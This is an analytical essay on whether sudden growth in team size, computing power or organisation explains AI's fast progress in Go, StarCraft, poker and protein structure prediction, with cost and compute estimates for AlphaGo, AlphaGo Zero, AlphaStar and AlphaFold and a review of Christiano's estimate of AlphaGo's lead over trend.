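# Did Large Teams and Budgets Cause AI's Fast Gains in Go, Protein Folding, Poker and StarCraft?

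## What does it mean to say that AI advanced fast because a field had been neglected?

In several fields, artificial intelligence (AI) went from mediocre results to the best in the world within a few years. The usual examples are the board game Go, protein structure prediction, poker and the video game StarCraft. The fast progress often began soon after a company put a team on a problem that academics and hobbyists had worked on for years with modest means. The *neglect explanation* is that progress sped up because research effort rose suddenly in a field that had received little. It implies that fields that already receive a lot of effort should not advance in such bursts.

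Go programs took over 30 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman play, according to AI Impacts (2020), a research group that collects historical evidence about AI progress. But the last part of that progress took 19 months. AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, first beat a professional player in October 2015 and beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the neglect explanation in an online discussion of what this history implies for general AI, meaning systems that can do most of what people can do. Another participant said the history seemed to imply that general AI would first match the average person, and that years or decades later a single project would take it from there to the best human level in a few months, though this felt wrong to them. Christiano replied that the pattern was "mostly an artifact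 of scaling up R&D effort really quickly". If a program plays like a median human and its developers then radically expand their research, it would not be so surprising for them to reach the level of the best human within a year. He argued that such a jump would be surprising for general AI, because by the time systems approach the average person, investment will already be too high for anyone to multiply it again that fast.

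The neglect explanation rests on a more general view of technology. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so when many people are trying, somebody builds the worse version first. When hardly anyone is trying, the worse versions don't get built, and the first serious team can skip several of them at once.

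Whether Go is a precedent for general AI depends on why progress in Go was so fast. If the reason was neglect, systems that a whole industry works on should take years to pass through human ability, with weaker versions visible along the way. The expected speed also affects how to prepare. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay on Christiano's dispute with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a slower change leaves more room to steer governments and companies and makes it less urgent to get every technical detail right in advance.

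### How long AI took to cross the human range

The *human range* in a task is the span of skill from a human beginner to the best human. A *traversal* is AI's progress from the bottom of that range to the top, and the *traversal time* is the number of years this takes.

Strength in games is commonly measured in *Elo*, a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest any human has reached. Go players use ranks, which rise from 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then through the amateur dan grades, and then through nine professional grades that lie closer together. A *stone* is one step of handicap in Go. It is also a unit of strength, equal to the Elo difference that one step offsets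 among strong amateurs, which DeepMind put at about 230 points.

AI Impacts dated five traversals as follows:

| Task | Beginner level | Top level | Years | Event at the top end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 | Chinook takes the title from Marion Tinsley |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 | A program's Elo passes the best human Elo |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
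| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 | AlphaStar beats a strong professional |
| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Error falls below that of a trained human |

These dates are uncertain. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the end of the traversal to 2006, when the program Rybka was rated higher than any human. In draughts, Chinook took the title when Tinsley withdrew with cancer after six draws, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) counts it only as close to the best player, not as superhuman. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives an informed guess for the start of the Go traversal, because early programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. Such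 gaps are common. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out that developers tested some programs only against experts, so nobody can say when those programs passed beginner level.

StarCraft has a different problem, because AI had not finished crossing the human range. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) uses as its end point the 5–0 victory of DeepMind's AlphaStar over MaNa, who had apparently placed 13th in that year's professional circuit. AlphaStar was still short of the best humans when it later played on the game's European servers, where it finished in the top 0.15% of 90,000 players, as Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reported.

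ImageNet is the exception where AI crossed the human range quickly, but that range is narrow and only roughly measured. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) takes the lower end from five untrained people, whose median accuracy was 81%, and the upper end from a single practised annotator, who had a 5.1% error rate. Hardly anyone trains seriously at labelling photographs, so the true top of the range may be higher. Progress was slower on medical images. An automated system from 1996 came close to eye specialists at detecting diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, but no system matched them on both missed cases and false alarms until Google's in 2016. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* gives the crossing time as about ten years, though these dates are twenty years apart.

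In January 2015, nine months before AlphaGo's first win over a professional, Grace argued in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that AI generally crosses the human range slowly: it took about four decades in chess and about two in backgammon, and was then near the end of a slow climb in Go. AlphaGo did not overturn this for the range as a whole, but it showed that the final part of a slow traversal can be very quick. This pattern would appear if a field progressed slowly until a company arrived where only a few enthusiasts had worked, or until somebody found a better method.

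Go gained a larger team and better methods at the same time, so we cannot separate their effects by timing alone. From 2006 the strong programs relied on *Monte Carlo tree search*, which judges a move by sampling many possible continuations of the game. DeepMind combined it with neural networks and with *self-play*, in which a program improves by playing against versions of itself. In October 2017 the company presented a version that had learned from self-play alone and won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, a lead of roughly 360 Elo points. To separate the effects of team size and methods, we have to compare this result with an *effort-adjusted trend*, the progress we would expect after allowing for changes in people, computing power and data. Christiano has attempted this comparison for Go using rough figures.

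Protein structure prediction has no comparable scale from human beginner to human champion. Researchers instead track progress through CASP, a contest held every two years in which groups predict protein structures that are not yet public. The usual score, GDT_TS, measures from 0 to 100 how closely a predicted structure matches the measured one. Here too, the question is whether scores rose faster than one would expect from the added effort.

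### Few people, little computing power, or poor organisation

"Neglected" can mean that few people worked on a problem. In that case, progress should jump when many more researchers join, and the size of the jump should depend on the number of newcomers relative to the work already done. Who pays them should matter little, so twenty more academics would have done about as well as twenty company researchers. Hiring them ten years earlier would have produced the result sooner.

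Neglect can also mean that a field had researchers but lacked computing power. The relevant measure is *training compute*, the total computation used to train a system. Researchers report it in operations or in *GPU-hours* (one graphics processor running for one hour), and multiplying GPU-hours by a rental price gives a rough cost. If computing power was the missing input, a handful of people with a large budget could produce the jump, and small groups should be able to repeat it some years later as chips get cheaper. Earlier investment then looks less attractive, because the same computation would have cost far more.

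A field might also have been neglected in the sense that its researchers were organised unproductively, for example in a dozen small labs that each wrote a whole program from scratch. An *industrial team*, meaning a research group employed by a company and given its own engineers and computing resources, could then outpace a larger field. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* offers some theoretical support for this. In its framework, an organisation may become more efficient as it grows, up to a threshold beyond which efficiency falls. If most academic groups are below that threshold, funding more groups of the same size would not achieve what one large team does.

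Christiano's forecast is safest if the shortage was one of people or computing power. *Frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the companies that build them, has a great deal of both. Organisation is another matter. A rich field can be badly organised, and if reorganisation was what produced the jump in Go, high spending is weaker protection against another one. (Whether crowded fields do jump is itself in dispute.)

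### A toy model of a team entering a field

Suppose, for illustration, that skill in a field rises with the base-2 logarithm of the total person-years spent on it, so each doubling adds one unit of skill. Take a field of 5 people with 50 person-years behind it. After another year the total is 55, and skill has risen by log₂(55/50), or about 0.14 units. If a team of 20 joins at the start of that year, the total reaches 75 instead and skill rises by log₂(75/50), or about 0.58 units, which is about 4.3 times as much.

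If the same 20 people joined a field of 1,000 with 10,000 person-years of work behind it, the gain would rise from log₂(11,000/10,000) to log₂(11,020/10,000), an increase of about 2%.

Without the newcomers, both fields progress at the same speed, because each adds a tenth to its accumulated effort in the year. You could not tell from the two progress curves alone which field was open to a jump. To speed up as much as the small field, the large one would have to take on 4,000 people at once. Even if all 25 people stay in the small field, its yearly progress falls back to the original 0.14 units in the ninth year, because the same yearly effort is added to a growing total.

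Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave some justification for the logarithm. He derived it by treating a field as many separate problems whose difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, so that about as many take 10 to 100 hours as take 100 to 1,000. Each batch takes ten times as much work as the one before. If hard problems bring no more benefit on average than easy ones, each batch brings about the same benefit, and so every doubling of total effort brings roughly the same benefit as any other. The result is much the same whether researchers choose the most rewarding problems first or work on all of them in parallel.

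But this argument is about the combined benefit of many disparate problems, and applying it to playing strength in a single game requires a further assumption. Cotton-Barratt also warns that the approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field, and excludes fields in which one discovery is much larger than the next biggest. A neglected field is close to its beginning, measured in person-years. The neglect explanation needs calculations for both the 5-person field and the 1,000-person field, and those for the 5-person field are therefore less reliable.

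Economists use a more flexible formula, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied to computer chess among other cases:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta A^{-\beta}I^{\lambda}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, *I* is the current research input and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder further progress becomes as *A* rises, and λ measures how well the work of many people adds up when they work at the same time. The toy model is the special case in which *A* is accumulated effort and θ, β and λ all equal 1. When λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.5, going from 5 people to 25 would make progress only about 2.2 times as fast at first. In the toy model, progress would be 5 times as fast at first and 4.3 times as fast over the year. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong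 diminishing returns of this sort, so the toy model probably overstates the effect of headcount.

The logarithmic curve also leaves out new ideas, computing power and thresholds. The open-source chess engine Stockfish improved mostly in small steps between 2013 and 2024, but its efficiency jumped in 2020, when chess programming was more than sixty years old. Erdil and colleagues attribute the jump to the introduction of neural networks. More computing power can speed up a field without adding researchers, because it allows bigger experiments. The curve implies that every extra hour of work brings some progress, but some projects yield nothing until they reach a certain size. A threshold can also come from how people measure progress. A Go program that gains one stone a year attracts little notice until it beats the champion.

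Even with a better model, somebody has to decide whether to count only the people who wrote Go programs or everyone who worked on neural networks and game-playing. Erdil and colleagues raise the same difficulty for chess, and note that in a new field the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one because it starts from a lower base. An advocate of the neglect explanation can therefore make almost any field look neglected by defining it narrowly enough. Ideally, one could identify the right count by checking it against the record of progress, which it should fit better than the assumption that effort makes no difference. Erdil and colleagues found that often no available count passes this test.

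## How large were the industrial projects, and what came before them?

Before DeepMind took up Go, the strongest Go programs had one or two developers each. Rémi Coulom started Crazy Stone in July 2005 and built it around Monte Carlo tree search, which he had devised. Game AI Forum's *Crazy Stone*, a tournament record, lists him as the only author, and in 2007 the program competed on a single node of a French research cluster. Coulom gave up on Go for nearly two years and returned after a Japanese software publisher asked in 2010 to license the program. The world market for Go software was worth about a million dollars. Crazy Stone's main rival, Zen, had two developers. Facebook's Darkforest, from 2015, had only one or two researchers behind it despite the company's size.

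DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo. The lower figure comes from a remark by David Silver, who led the research, and the upper is the number of authors on the paper announcing the program. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* also gives 20, and contrasts AlphaGo with Deep Blue, which a dedicated team of engineers spent ten years building. Chess therefore had its big industrial project almost two decades before Go did.

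The table compares these projects with others in StarCraft, poker, protein structure prediction and Dota 2, a five-a-side video game in which OpenAI Five beat the world champions in 2019. Several projects used tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks. The last column gives roughly what an outsider would have paid to rent the hardware for the final training run.

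| Project | People | Hardware | Training compute | Rental cost, final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1 | 1 cluster node (2007), 64 cores (2014) | no figure | no figure |
| Zen | 2 | 64 cores (2014) | no figure | no figure |
| Darkforest | 1–2 | no single figure | no figure | no figure |
| StarCraft bots | mostly individuals and student groups | ordinary PCs | no figure | no figure |
| AlphaGo (2015) | 15–20 | 50 GPUs to train, 176 to play | about 35,000 GPU-hours | $35,000–$105,000 |
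| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 17 | about 2,000–6,400 TPUs to train, 4 to play | 1.6 × 10²³ operations | $9–35 million |
| AlphaStar (2019) | 42 | 384 TPUs | about 2 × 10²³ operations | $3.2 million |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | about 25 | 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores (2018 version) | about 7 × 10²² operations | no reliable figure |
| AlphaFold 1 (2018) | 19 | 8 GPUs | about 1,000 GPU-hours | $1,000–$3,000 |
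| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | 34 | 16 TPU units of 8 cores | about 2 × 10²¹ operations | $34,000 |
| DeepStack (2016) | 10 | 6,144 CPU cores and 20 GPUs | 175 core-years, half a GPU-year | about $25,000 |
| Libratus (2017) | 2 | a university supercomputer | 12 million core-hours | about $140,000 |
| Pluribus (2019) | 2 | one 64-core server | 12,400 core-hours | $144 |

### Where the figures come from

The headcounts for the larger projects are mostly author counts, which are a poor measure of effort. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) lists 42 authors for AlphaStar but marks only 20 of them as equal main contributors, and one of the 42 was a professional StarCraft player. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), the AlphaGo Zero paper, has 17 authors, seven of whom designed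 and wrote the learning algorithm. Another, Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to the first AlphaGo, helped with evaluation. Author lists include managers and advisers who may have given the project a few hours a week, and they leave out the engineers who designed Google's chips and the software that ran on them. The toy model in the last section requires person-years, which these author lists don't provide.

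Hardware figures are easy to misread because a game program uses one set of machines to train and another to play. Google DeepMind (2017) charted the power consumption of the machines that successive AlphaGo versions used to play. It fell from over 40,000 watts for the first version's 176 GPUs to about 10,000 for the 48 TPUs used against the champion Lee Sedol, and then to very little for AlphaGo Zero's four TPUs. *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* quotes Silver as concluding from the change that "algorithms matter much more than either computing or data available". The drop in playing hardware only partly supports this, because a network trained with more computing power can play well on a small machine, and AlphaGo Zero's training took thousands of TPUs. For this reason, Modern Descartes' *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), an analysis by a software engineer, called the four TPUs the wrong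 number to focus on.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. But 36 hours on 2,000 TPUs is 72,000 TPU-hours, or about eight years on a single TPU.

There are two usual ways to estimate training compute. One is to count the operations in a single pass through the network and multiply by the number of passes. The other is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed they actually reached, which outsiders commonly take to be about a third. AlphaStar's compute in the table comes from the second method. Vinyals and colleagues trained 12 agents on 32 third-generation TPUs each, for 44 days. Each of these 384 units had a top speed of about 420 trillion operations per second, so

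$$384 \times (4.2\times10^{14}) \times (44 \times 86{,}400) \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 2\times10^{23}.$$

The utilisation figure is an assumption, and the calculation is easy to get wrong in other ways. An earlier public calculation for AlphaStar gave a result about twelve times higher.

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives AlphaGo Zero's compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the total is about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI reported about 770 petaflop/s-days for OpenAI Five.

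Training compute can also be used to estimate cost. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a dataset of notable models, did this for 124 systems in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). It divided each system's compute by the amount of computation a dollar of GPU hardware bought. This method covers only the final training run, and Epoch AI warns that the true costs could be several times larger or smaller. When a paper reports the number of chips and the hours they ran, multiplying chip-hours by a rental price is simpler, and most costs in the table are estimated this way. For AlphaGo and AlphaFold 1, the assumed price is $1 to $3 per GPU-hour.

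The poker costs use lower prices, the cloud spot rates for capacity that the provider can take back at any time. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who built Libratus and Pluribus, put Pluribus's training at $144 at spot rates, or a little over one cent per core-hour. The table applies the same price to Libratus and to DeepStack, a poker program from the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, and adds the cost of DeepStack's GPU time. At ordinary rates, the poker costs would be several times higher.

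### How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?

AlphaStar makes a good first example because its paper reports everything except the price. The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* (2019) took Google's public rate of $8 per hour for a TPU unit of eight cores:

$$384 \text{ units} \times 44 \text{ days} \times 24 \text{ hours} \times \$8 = \$3{,}244{,}032.$$

The sum leaves out the ordinary processors that ran the StarCraft games. AlphaStar already ranked above 84% of human players after imitating human games, before this training began. The first 27 days of training cost about $2.0 million at list price and took it into the top 0.5%. The other 17 days cost about $1.25 million and took it into the top 0.15%.

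AlphaGo Zero is harder, since its paper does not report how many machines generated the training games. The widely repeated figure of $35 million is an outsider's estimate that fills this gap with assumptions. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) starts from the shorter of two training runs, in which the program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. The calculation then goes as follows:

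1. At an assumed 211 moves per game, 4.9 million games contain about 1.03 billion moves.
2. At 0.4 seconds each, these moves take about 115,000 machine-hours.
3. To fit this into 72 hours, about 1,595 machines must run in parallel.
4. With an assumed four TPUs per machine, that makes about 6,380 TPUs and 460,000 TPU-hours.
5. At $6.50 per TPU-hour, Google's public price in March 2018, the run costs $2,986,822.

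The longer run lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. Its network had twice as many layers, so the estimate doubles the time per move to 0.8 seconds. The same steps then give $35,354,222, though the estimate relies on too many guesses to justify eight significant figures.

The weakest guess is that the machines generating the training games had four TPUs each, the number Silver and colleagues reported for AlphaGo Zero's matches against other programs. Modern Descartes had made nearly the same calculation three months earlier, with 250 moves per game, and also arrived at just under 2,000 games in progress at once. But it took this to mean about 2,000 TPUs in total, and added that Aja Huang, who co-wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper, had confirmed the number. At $6.50 an hour each, running 2,000 TPUs for the full 40 days would cost about $12.5 million.

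The price has a problem of its own. The unit that Google rented out for $6.50 an hour held four chips. If DeepMind's paper counts single chips, then one rented unit corresponds to a whole self-play machine, and the $35.4 million falls to about $8.8 million. (The chips may not have been of the same generation either, in which case the price is only a stand-in.)

These are all prices a customer would pay, but Google owned the chips. Carey guessed that cloud computing costs customers about ten times what it costs Google, so the $35 million run would have cost Google about $3 million. With the lower estimates of how much hardware the run used, Google's cost would be nearer $1 million. The published facts therefore allow a figure anywhere from about $1 million to $35 million for the same training run, depending on how one reads "4 TPUs" and whether one counts Google's cost or the customer's price.

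Part of the confusion is that $35 million also appears in reports as the purchase price of hardware. Carey quotes a press report that, according to DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, the company trained AlphaGo Zero on hardware that cost up to $35 million and was also used for other projects. This equipment lasts for years, and the match between its price and the rental estimate is a coincidence. *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* reports that Hassabis put the hardware cost at $25 million, but gives this as the cost of just four TPUs. That can't be right for four chips, but it would be reasonable for a training fleet of 2,000 TPUs at $12,500 each. If equipment worth $35 million has a working life of three years, 40 days of it cost about $1.3 million before electricity, which fits the low end of the range.

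For an amateur, none of these prices was within reach. In *Zero performance*, a message to a computer Go mailing list, a Go programmer calculated that one move of self-play would take 9.3 seconds on his own machine. Repeating the longer run would have taken him about 1,700 years. (Projects such as KataGo later got by on far less.)

AlphaGo Zero's $35 million training run can't explain how Go programs passed the best humans, because AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol 19 months before AlphaGo Zero came out. The version that first beat a professional, in 2015, trained on 50 GPUs for about three weeks on human games, one day of self-play, and a week for the network that judges positions. This adds up to 34,800 GPU-hours, worth perhaps $35,000 to $105,000. The version that beat Lee Sedol used larger networks and more rounds of training, so it cost more, though no reliable figure exists.

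### What the final run leaves out

Researchers rarely get a system right the first time. Silver and colleagues used a network from a preliminary run to tune AlphaGo Zero's search settings for the three-day run, then used the network from that run to retune them for the 40-day run. They also trained a separate network on human games, and four more to compare designs. Vinyals and colleagues trained many reduced versions of AlphaStar to find out which parts mattered. To save computation, they used a single map and capped the length of training. These are only the experiments that made it into the papers, and most failed experiments are never reported.

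Libratus is the exception, because Brown and Sandholm published a breakdown of its computing. The project used about 25 million core-hours. About 13 million went to exploratory experiments and evaluation, leaving 12 million, a little under half, for the program that played. For AlphaGo Zero, Carey raises the figure from about $3 million for the final run to between $3 million and $10 million for the whole experiment.

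Evaluation during training added little computation. After every 1,000 training steps, AlphaGo Zero's newest network played 400 games against the best one so far. Over the 700,000 steps of the three-day run, this comes to 280,000 games, about 6% on top of the 4.9 million training games.

Salaries were probably a larger expense. Suppose, for illustration, that one person-year cost DeepMind $300,000. If AlphaGo Zero's 17 authors each worked on it for a year, they would have cost $5.1 million, more than the internal cost of the final run based on Carey's figures. AlphaStar's 42 authors would have cost $12.6 million a year, about four times the list price of its final training. For AlphaFold 2, two months of one researcher's salary would have exceeded the $34,000 rental price of the hardware for the final run.

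DeepMind's filed accounts give only an upper limit for these sums. The company's staff costs were about £105 million in 2016, £200 million in 2017 and just under £400 million in 2018. Its loss before tax grew from about £300 million in 2017 to £470 million in 2018. The accounts do not divide the staff costs by project, and by then DeepMind had hundreds of employees working on health care, speech synthesis and basic research as well as games and proteins. The loss is even less informative, because DeepMind's income came mostly from other companies in the Google group and the size of the loss depended partly on what they paid for its services. The rapid growth in staff costs is evidence that Google was investing heavily in AI research in general, but it is weak evidence of how much went into Go.

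### How much larger were the new projects?

In Go, AlphaGo's team was roughly 8 to 20 times as large as those behind Crazy Stone, Zen or Darkforest. This is the most reliable ratio for any of the fields, though it compares AlphaGo's team with individual teams rather than with everyone who wrote Go programs. Twenty people at the assumed salary would have cost $6 million a year, about six times the value of the world market for Go software. Training compute can't be meaningfully compared, because there is no record of how much the older programs used, and they depended much less on training. To play, AlphaGo used 176 GPUs and about 1,200 CPUs, while Crazy Stone and Zen used 64 cores. Yet some entrants in the main computer Go tournament had run their programs on supercomputers with 2,048 cores, and their programmers reported that the extra power helped only to a limited extent. So a shortage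 of processors cannot have been the only thing holding Go programs back before 2015.

For StarCraft, Vinyals and colleagues refer to a decade of competitions between bots, most of them built by individuals and student groups. AlphaStar had 20 main contributors, at least ten times as many people as developed a typical bot. They may not have outnumbered all the bot developers combined, and nobody seems to have counted the hours those developers worked. Hobbyists drew no salary and had little reason to log their computing time, so AlphaStar's compute and spending can't be reliably compared with theirs.

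Poker does not follow the pattern. DeepStack had ten authors and Libratus two, and both came from universities. Libratus used about 16 times as many core-hours as DeepStack counting its experiments, or 8 times without them. Pluribus, which later played six-player poker, had two authors and used 12,400 core-hours for its final training, about a thousandth of what the final Libratus took. Facebook was a partner in Pluribus, but neither the team nor the computing power grew sharply.

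For proteins, the papers allow ratios only between DeepMind's own two systems, AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, and not between DeepMind and the dozens of academic groups in the field. The author list grew from 19 to 34, and the rental cost of the final run rose by a factor of between 11 and 34. The cost ratio is shaky because AlphaFold 1's figure covers just one network, which predicted distances within the protein. Both costs are tiny next to AlphaStar's. A university group could have paid for either final run out of an ordinary grant, though not for 34 people and all the earlier experiments.

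No ratios can be calculated for Dota 2. The OpenAI Five paper has about 25 authors and reports the training compute, but there was no established line of strong Dota programs before OpenAI Five, and there is no reliable estimate of the project's cost.

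## Was AlphaGo ahead of trend once its resources are counted?

Before AlphaGo, Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, pieced this rate together from incomplete records. In challenge matches that ran until 2000, the year's best program played strong young humans with a head start of extra stones on the board. The head start that programs needed shrank by a little under one stone a year on average, though it fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and at another point did not change for three years. From 2009 to 2013, the program Zen's rating on KGS, an online server where people and programs play each other, rose by close to one dan a year. For the 1980s, Grace had little more than informed guesses.

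Faster computers may account for about half of this progress. Doubling the number of simulated games a program ran per move added roughly 100 Elo, and each further doubling added somewhat less. The other half, about 100 Elo a year, came from better programs. So the trend before AlphaGo already included a steady rise in computing power.

Christiano puts the best programs of 2012 at 4 to 5 amateur dan and treats the one-stone trend as lasting until 2015. But Grace's data stop in 2013, and progress then seems to have slowed. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who analysed AlphaGo's results in early 2016, noted that the top program ranks on KGS had been rising more slowly in recent years.

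Progress picked up again in late 2015, as programs adopted neural networks. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes Facebook's Darkforest, a network trained on records of human games to predict the next few moves. Training took about two weeks on four GPUs. The first version began playing on KGS in August 2015, at around 1 dan. A later version held 3 dan without looking ahead, and 5 dan with Monte Carlo tree search. Small gains in prediction mattered a lot. The best network predicted only about two percentage points more moves correctly than an earlier one by members of the AlphaGo team, but it won 73% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program, compared with 11% for the earlier network.

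Darkforest gained two to three dan in a few months, but this only brought it level with the best existing programs. There is less evidence that the best programs themselves had improved. An experimental version of Zen, reportedly helped by neural networks, briefly reached about 7 dan in January 2016.

### How much did AlphaGo gain from hardware?

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, ran a tournament between AlphaGo and older programs, with five seconds per move. The 2015 version of Crazy Stone was rated 1,929 Elo and Zen 1,888. AlphaGo reached 2,890 on a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, and 3,140 on the cluster used against Fan Hui. Crazy Stone and Zen ran on the same kind of single machine but could use only part of it. Crazy Stone used 32 CPUs, Zen used 8, and neither used the GPUs.

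DeepMind also measured how AlphaGo's strength changed with its hardware, this time with two seconds per move:

| GPUs | CPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

Brundage read these results as showing that hardware alone could take AlphaGo from about 2,200 Elo to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength. He argued that Go had two states of the art. Crazy Stone showed what a tiny team could do with modest computing power, while the cluster version of AlphaGo showed what over a dozen top researchers could do with far more. On this view, comparing the two programs directly overstates how fast Go programs had improved, because nobody had previously tried to build one with the larger resources. He suggested running Crazy Stone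 or Zen on a similar cluster to see how much of the gap would remain.

Hardware explains less of the gap than this range suggests. More than half of the 987 points came from adding a second GPU, while going from 8 GPUs to 280 added only 278 points. Even with one GPU and less thinking time, AlphaGo was about 250 points stronger than Crazy Stone. On a single machine with eight GPUs, it was already at professional level, with a rating close to Fan Hui's 2,908.

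Nobody seems to have run the experiment that Brundage proposed, but Grace's figures give a rough ceiling for the result. The cluster had about 38 times as many CPUs as Crazy Stone used, which is 5.2 doublings. At 100 Elo per doubling, Crazy Stone would have gained at most about 520 points and reached 2,450, still about 690 points, or three stones, behind AlphaGo. The true gain would probably have been smaller, since returns diminish and the programs that Grace looked at scaled worse on clusters than on single machines.

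Brundage also wondered whether AlphaGo owed its strength to a large collection of human games from KGS. Smaller groups could have obtained similar data, since the public KGS records that Tian and Zhu had access to contained about 170,000 games, slightly more than the 160,000 that DeepMind used.

A more direct way to separate hardware from method is to take AlphaGo apart. It used two kinds of neural network: a *policy network*, which suggests promising moves, and a *value network*, which estimates who is winning. Silver and colleagues tested versions without one or both of them on the eight-GPU machine. With the policy network but no value network, AlphaGo was rated 2,416. The gap of 1,211 points between Crazy Stone and the cluster version therefore breaks down roughly as follows:

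- 487 points between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo with only the policy network
- 474 points from adding the value network
- 250 points from moving to the cluster

Small teams were already making the first of these gains, since Darkforest also combined tree search with a network that predicted moves. The value network was new and took more computing power. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. Training it took about a quarter of the GPU-hours counted earlier for AlphaGo, or roughly $8,000 to $25,000, excluding the cost of generating the games. A university lab could have paid that, though a hobbyist would have hesitated.

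This breakdown probably understates what the networks contributed. Without either network, AlphaGo was rated 1,457, well below Crazy Stone. The simulated games in its search used less handcrafted Go knowledge than those of the best older programs. Adding both networks raised AlphaGo's rating by 1,433 points on the same machine.

### Christiano's estimate of a ten-year lead

In a written debate with Yudkowsky in 2021, Christiano tried to estimate how far ahead of trend DeepMind had been, starting with a rough count in stones. The version that beat Fan Hui was 4 to 5 stones stronger than the programs of 2012, about four years earlier. One of those stones came from greater computing power during play, which matches the 250 points from the cluster. On this count, the first AlphaGo was almost exactly on trend.

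DeepMind's later self-taught program was about 8 stones stronger again. Christiano concluded that it was 7 to 10 stones ahead of trend, attributed about 3 of them to computing power, and called the result five or six years. After Yudkowsky questioned the use of stones, Christiano redid the calculation in Elo:

1. The self-taught program was about 3,200 Elo stronger than the programs of 2012.
2. At the earlier pace of about 200 Elo a year, that is 16 years of progress.
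3. It took about 5 years, which puts the program 11 years ahead.
4. Better hardware during play accounts for at least 2 of those years, leaving 9.
5. Self-play exaggerates rating differences between the strongest programs, so the lead is more like 7 to 9 years.

He later gave an all-things-considered best guess of about 10 years, and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5". He did not explain why this was above his own range.

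Christiano called the program AlphaZero, the name of a later DeepMind program that also played chess and shogi. His figure comes from the AlphaGo Zero paper, in which Silver and colleagues rate AlphaGo Zero at 5,185, which is 3,256 points above Crazy Stone. He has the size of the gap right, but he counted the years from 2012 when the Crazy Stone rating is for the program's 2015 version. DeepMind had carried that rating over from the 2016 paper.

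The table shows how much this matters. It uses Christiano's 200 Elo a year and makes no allowance for hardware or inflated ratings.

| Version | Date | Elo | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years of progress | Years ahead, counting from 2012 | Years ahead, counting from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,215 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 1,810 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
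| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 2,929 | 15 | 10 | 13 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 3,256 | 16 | 11 | 14 |

Measuring the lead from Crazy Stone in 2015 also has a drawback, because it overstates DeepMind's lead over the long-term trend if the older programs had fallen behind that trend by then. Crazy Stone's best rank on KGS was 6 dan, one or two dan above Christiano's figure for 2012. Adding 230 to 460 points for that difference and counting from 2012 gives AlphaGo Zero a lead of 12 to 14 years. Either way, the correction makes the lead larger.

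Correcting for inflated ratings would instead reduce AlphaGo's lead. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that its ratings would be unrealistically high if they came only from programs playing each other, so they included the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. But no human games support the part of the scale above the version that beat Lee Sedol, which makes up 1,446 of the 3,256 points. If a third of that part is inflation, the lead shrinks by about 2.4 years.

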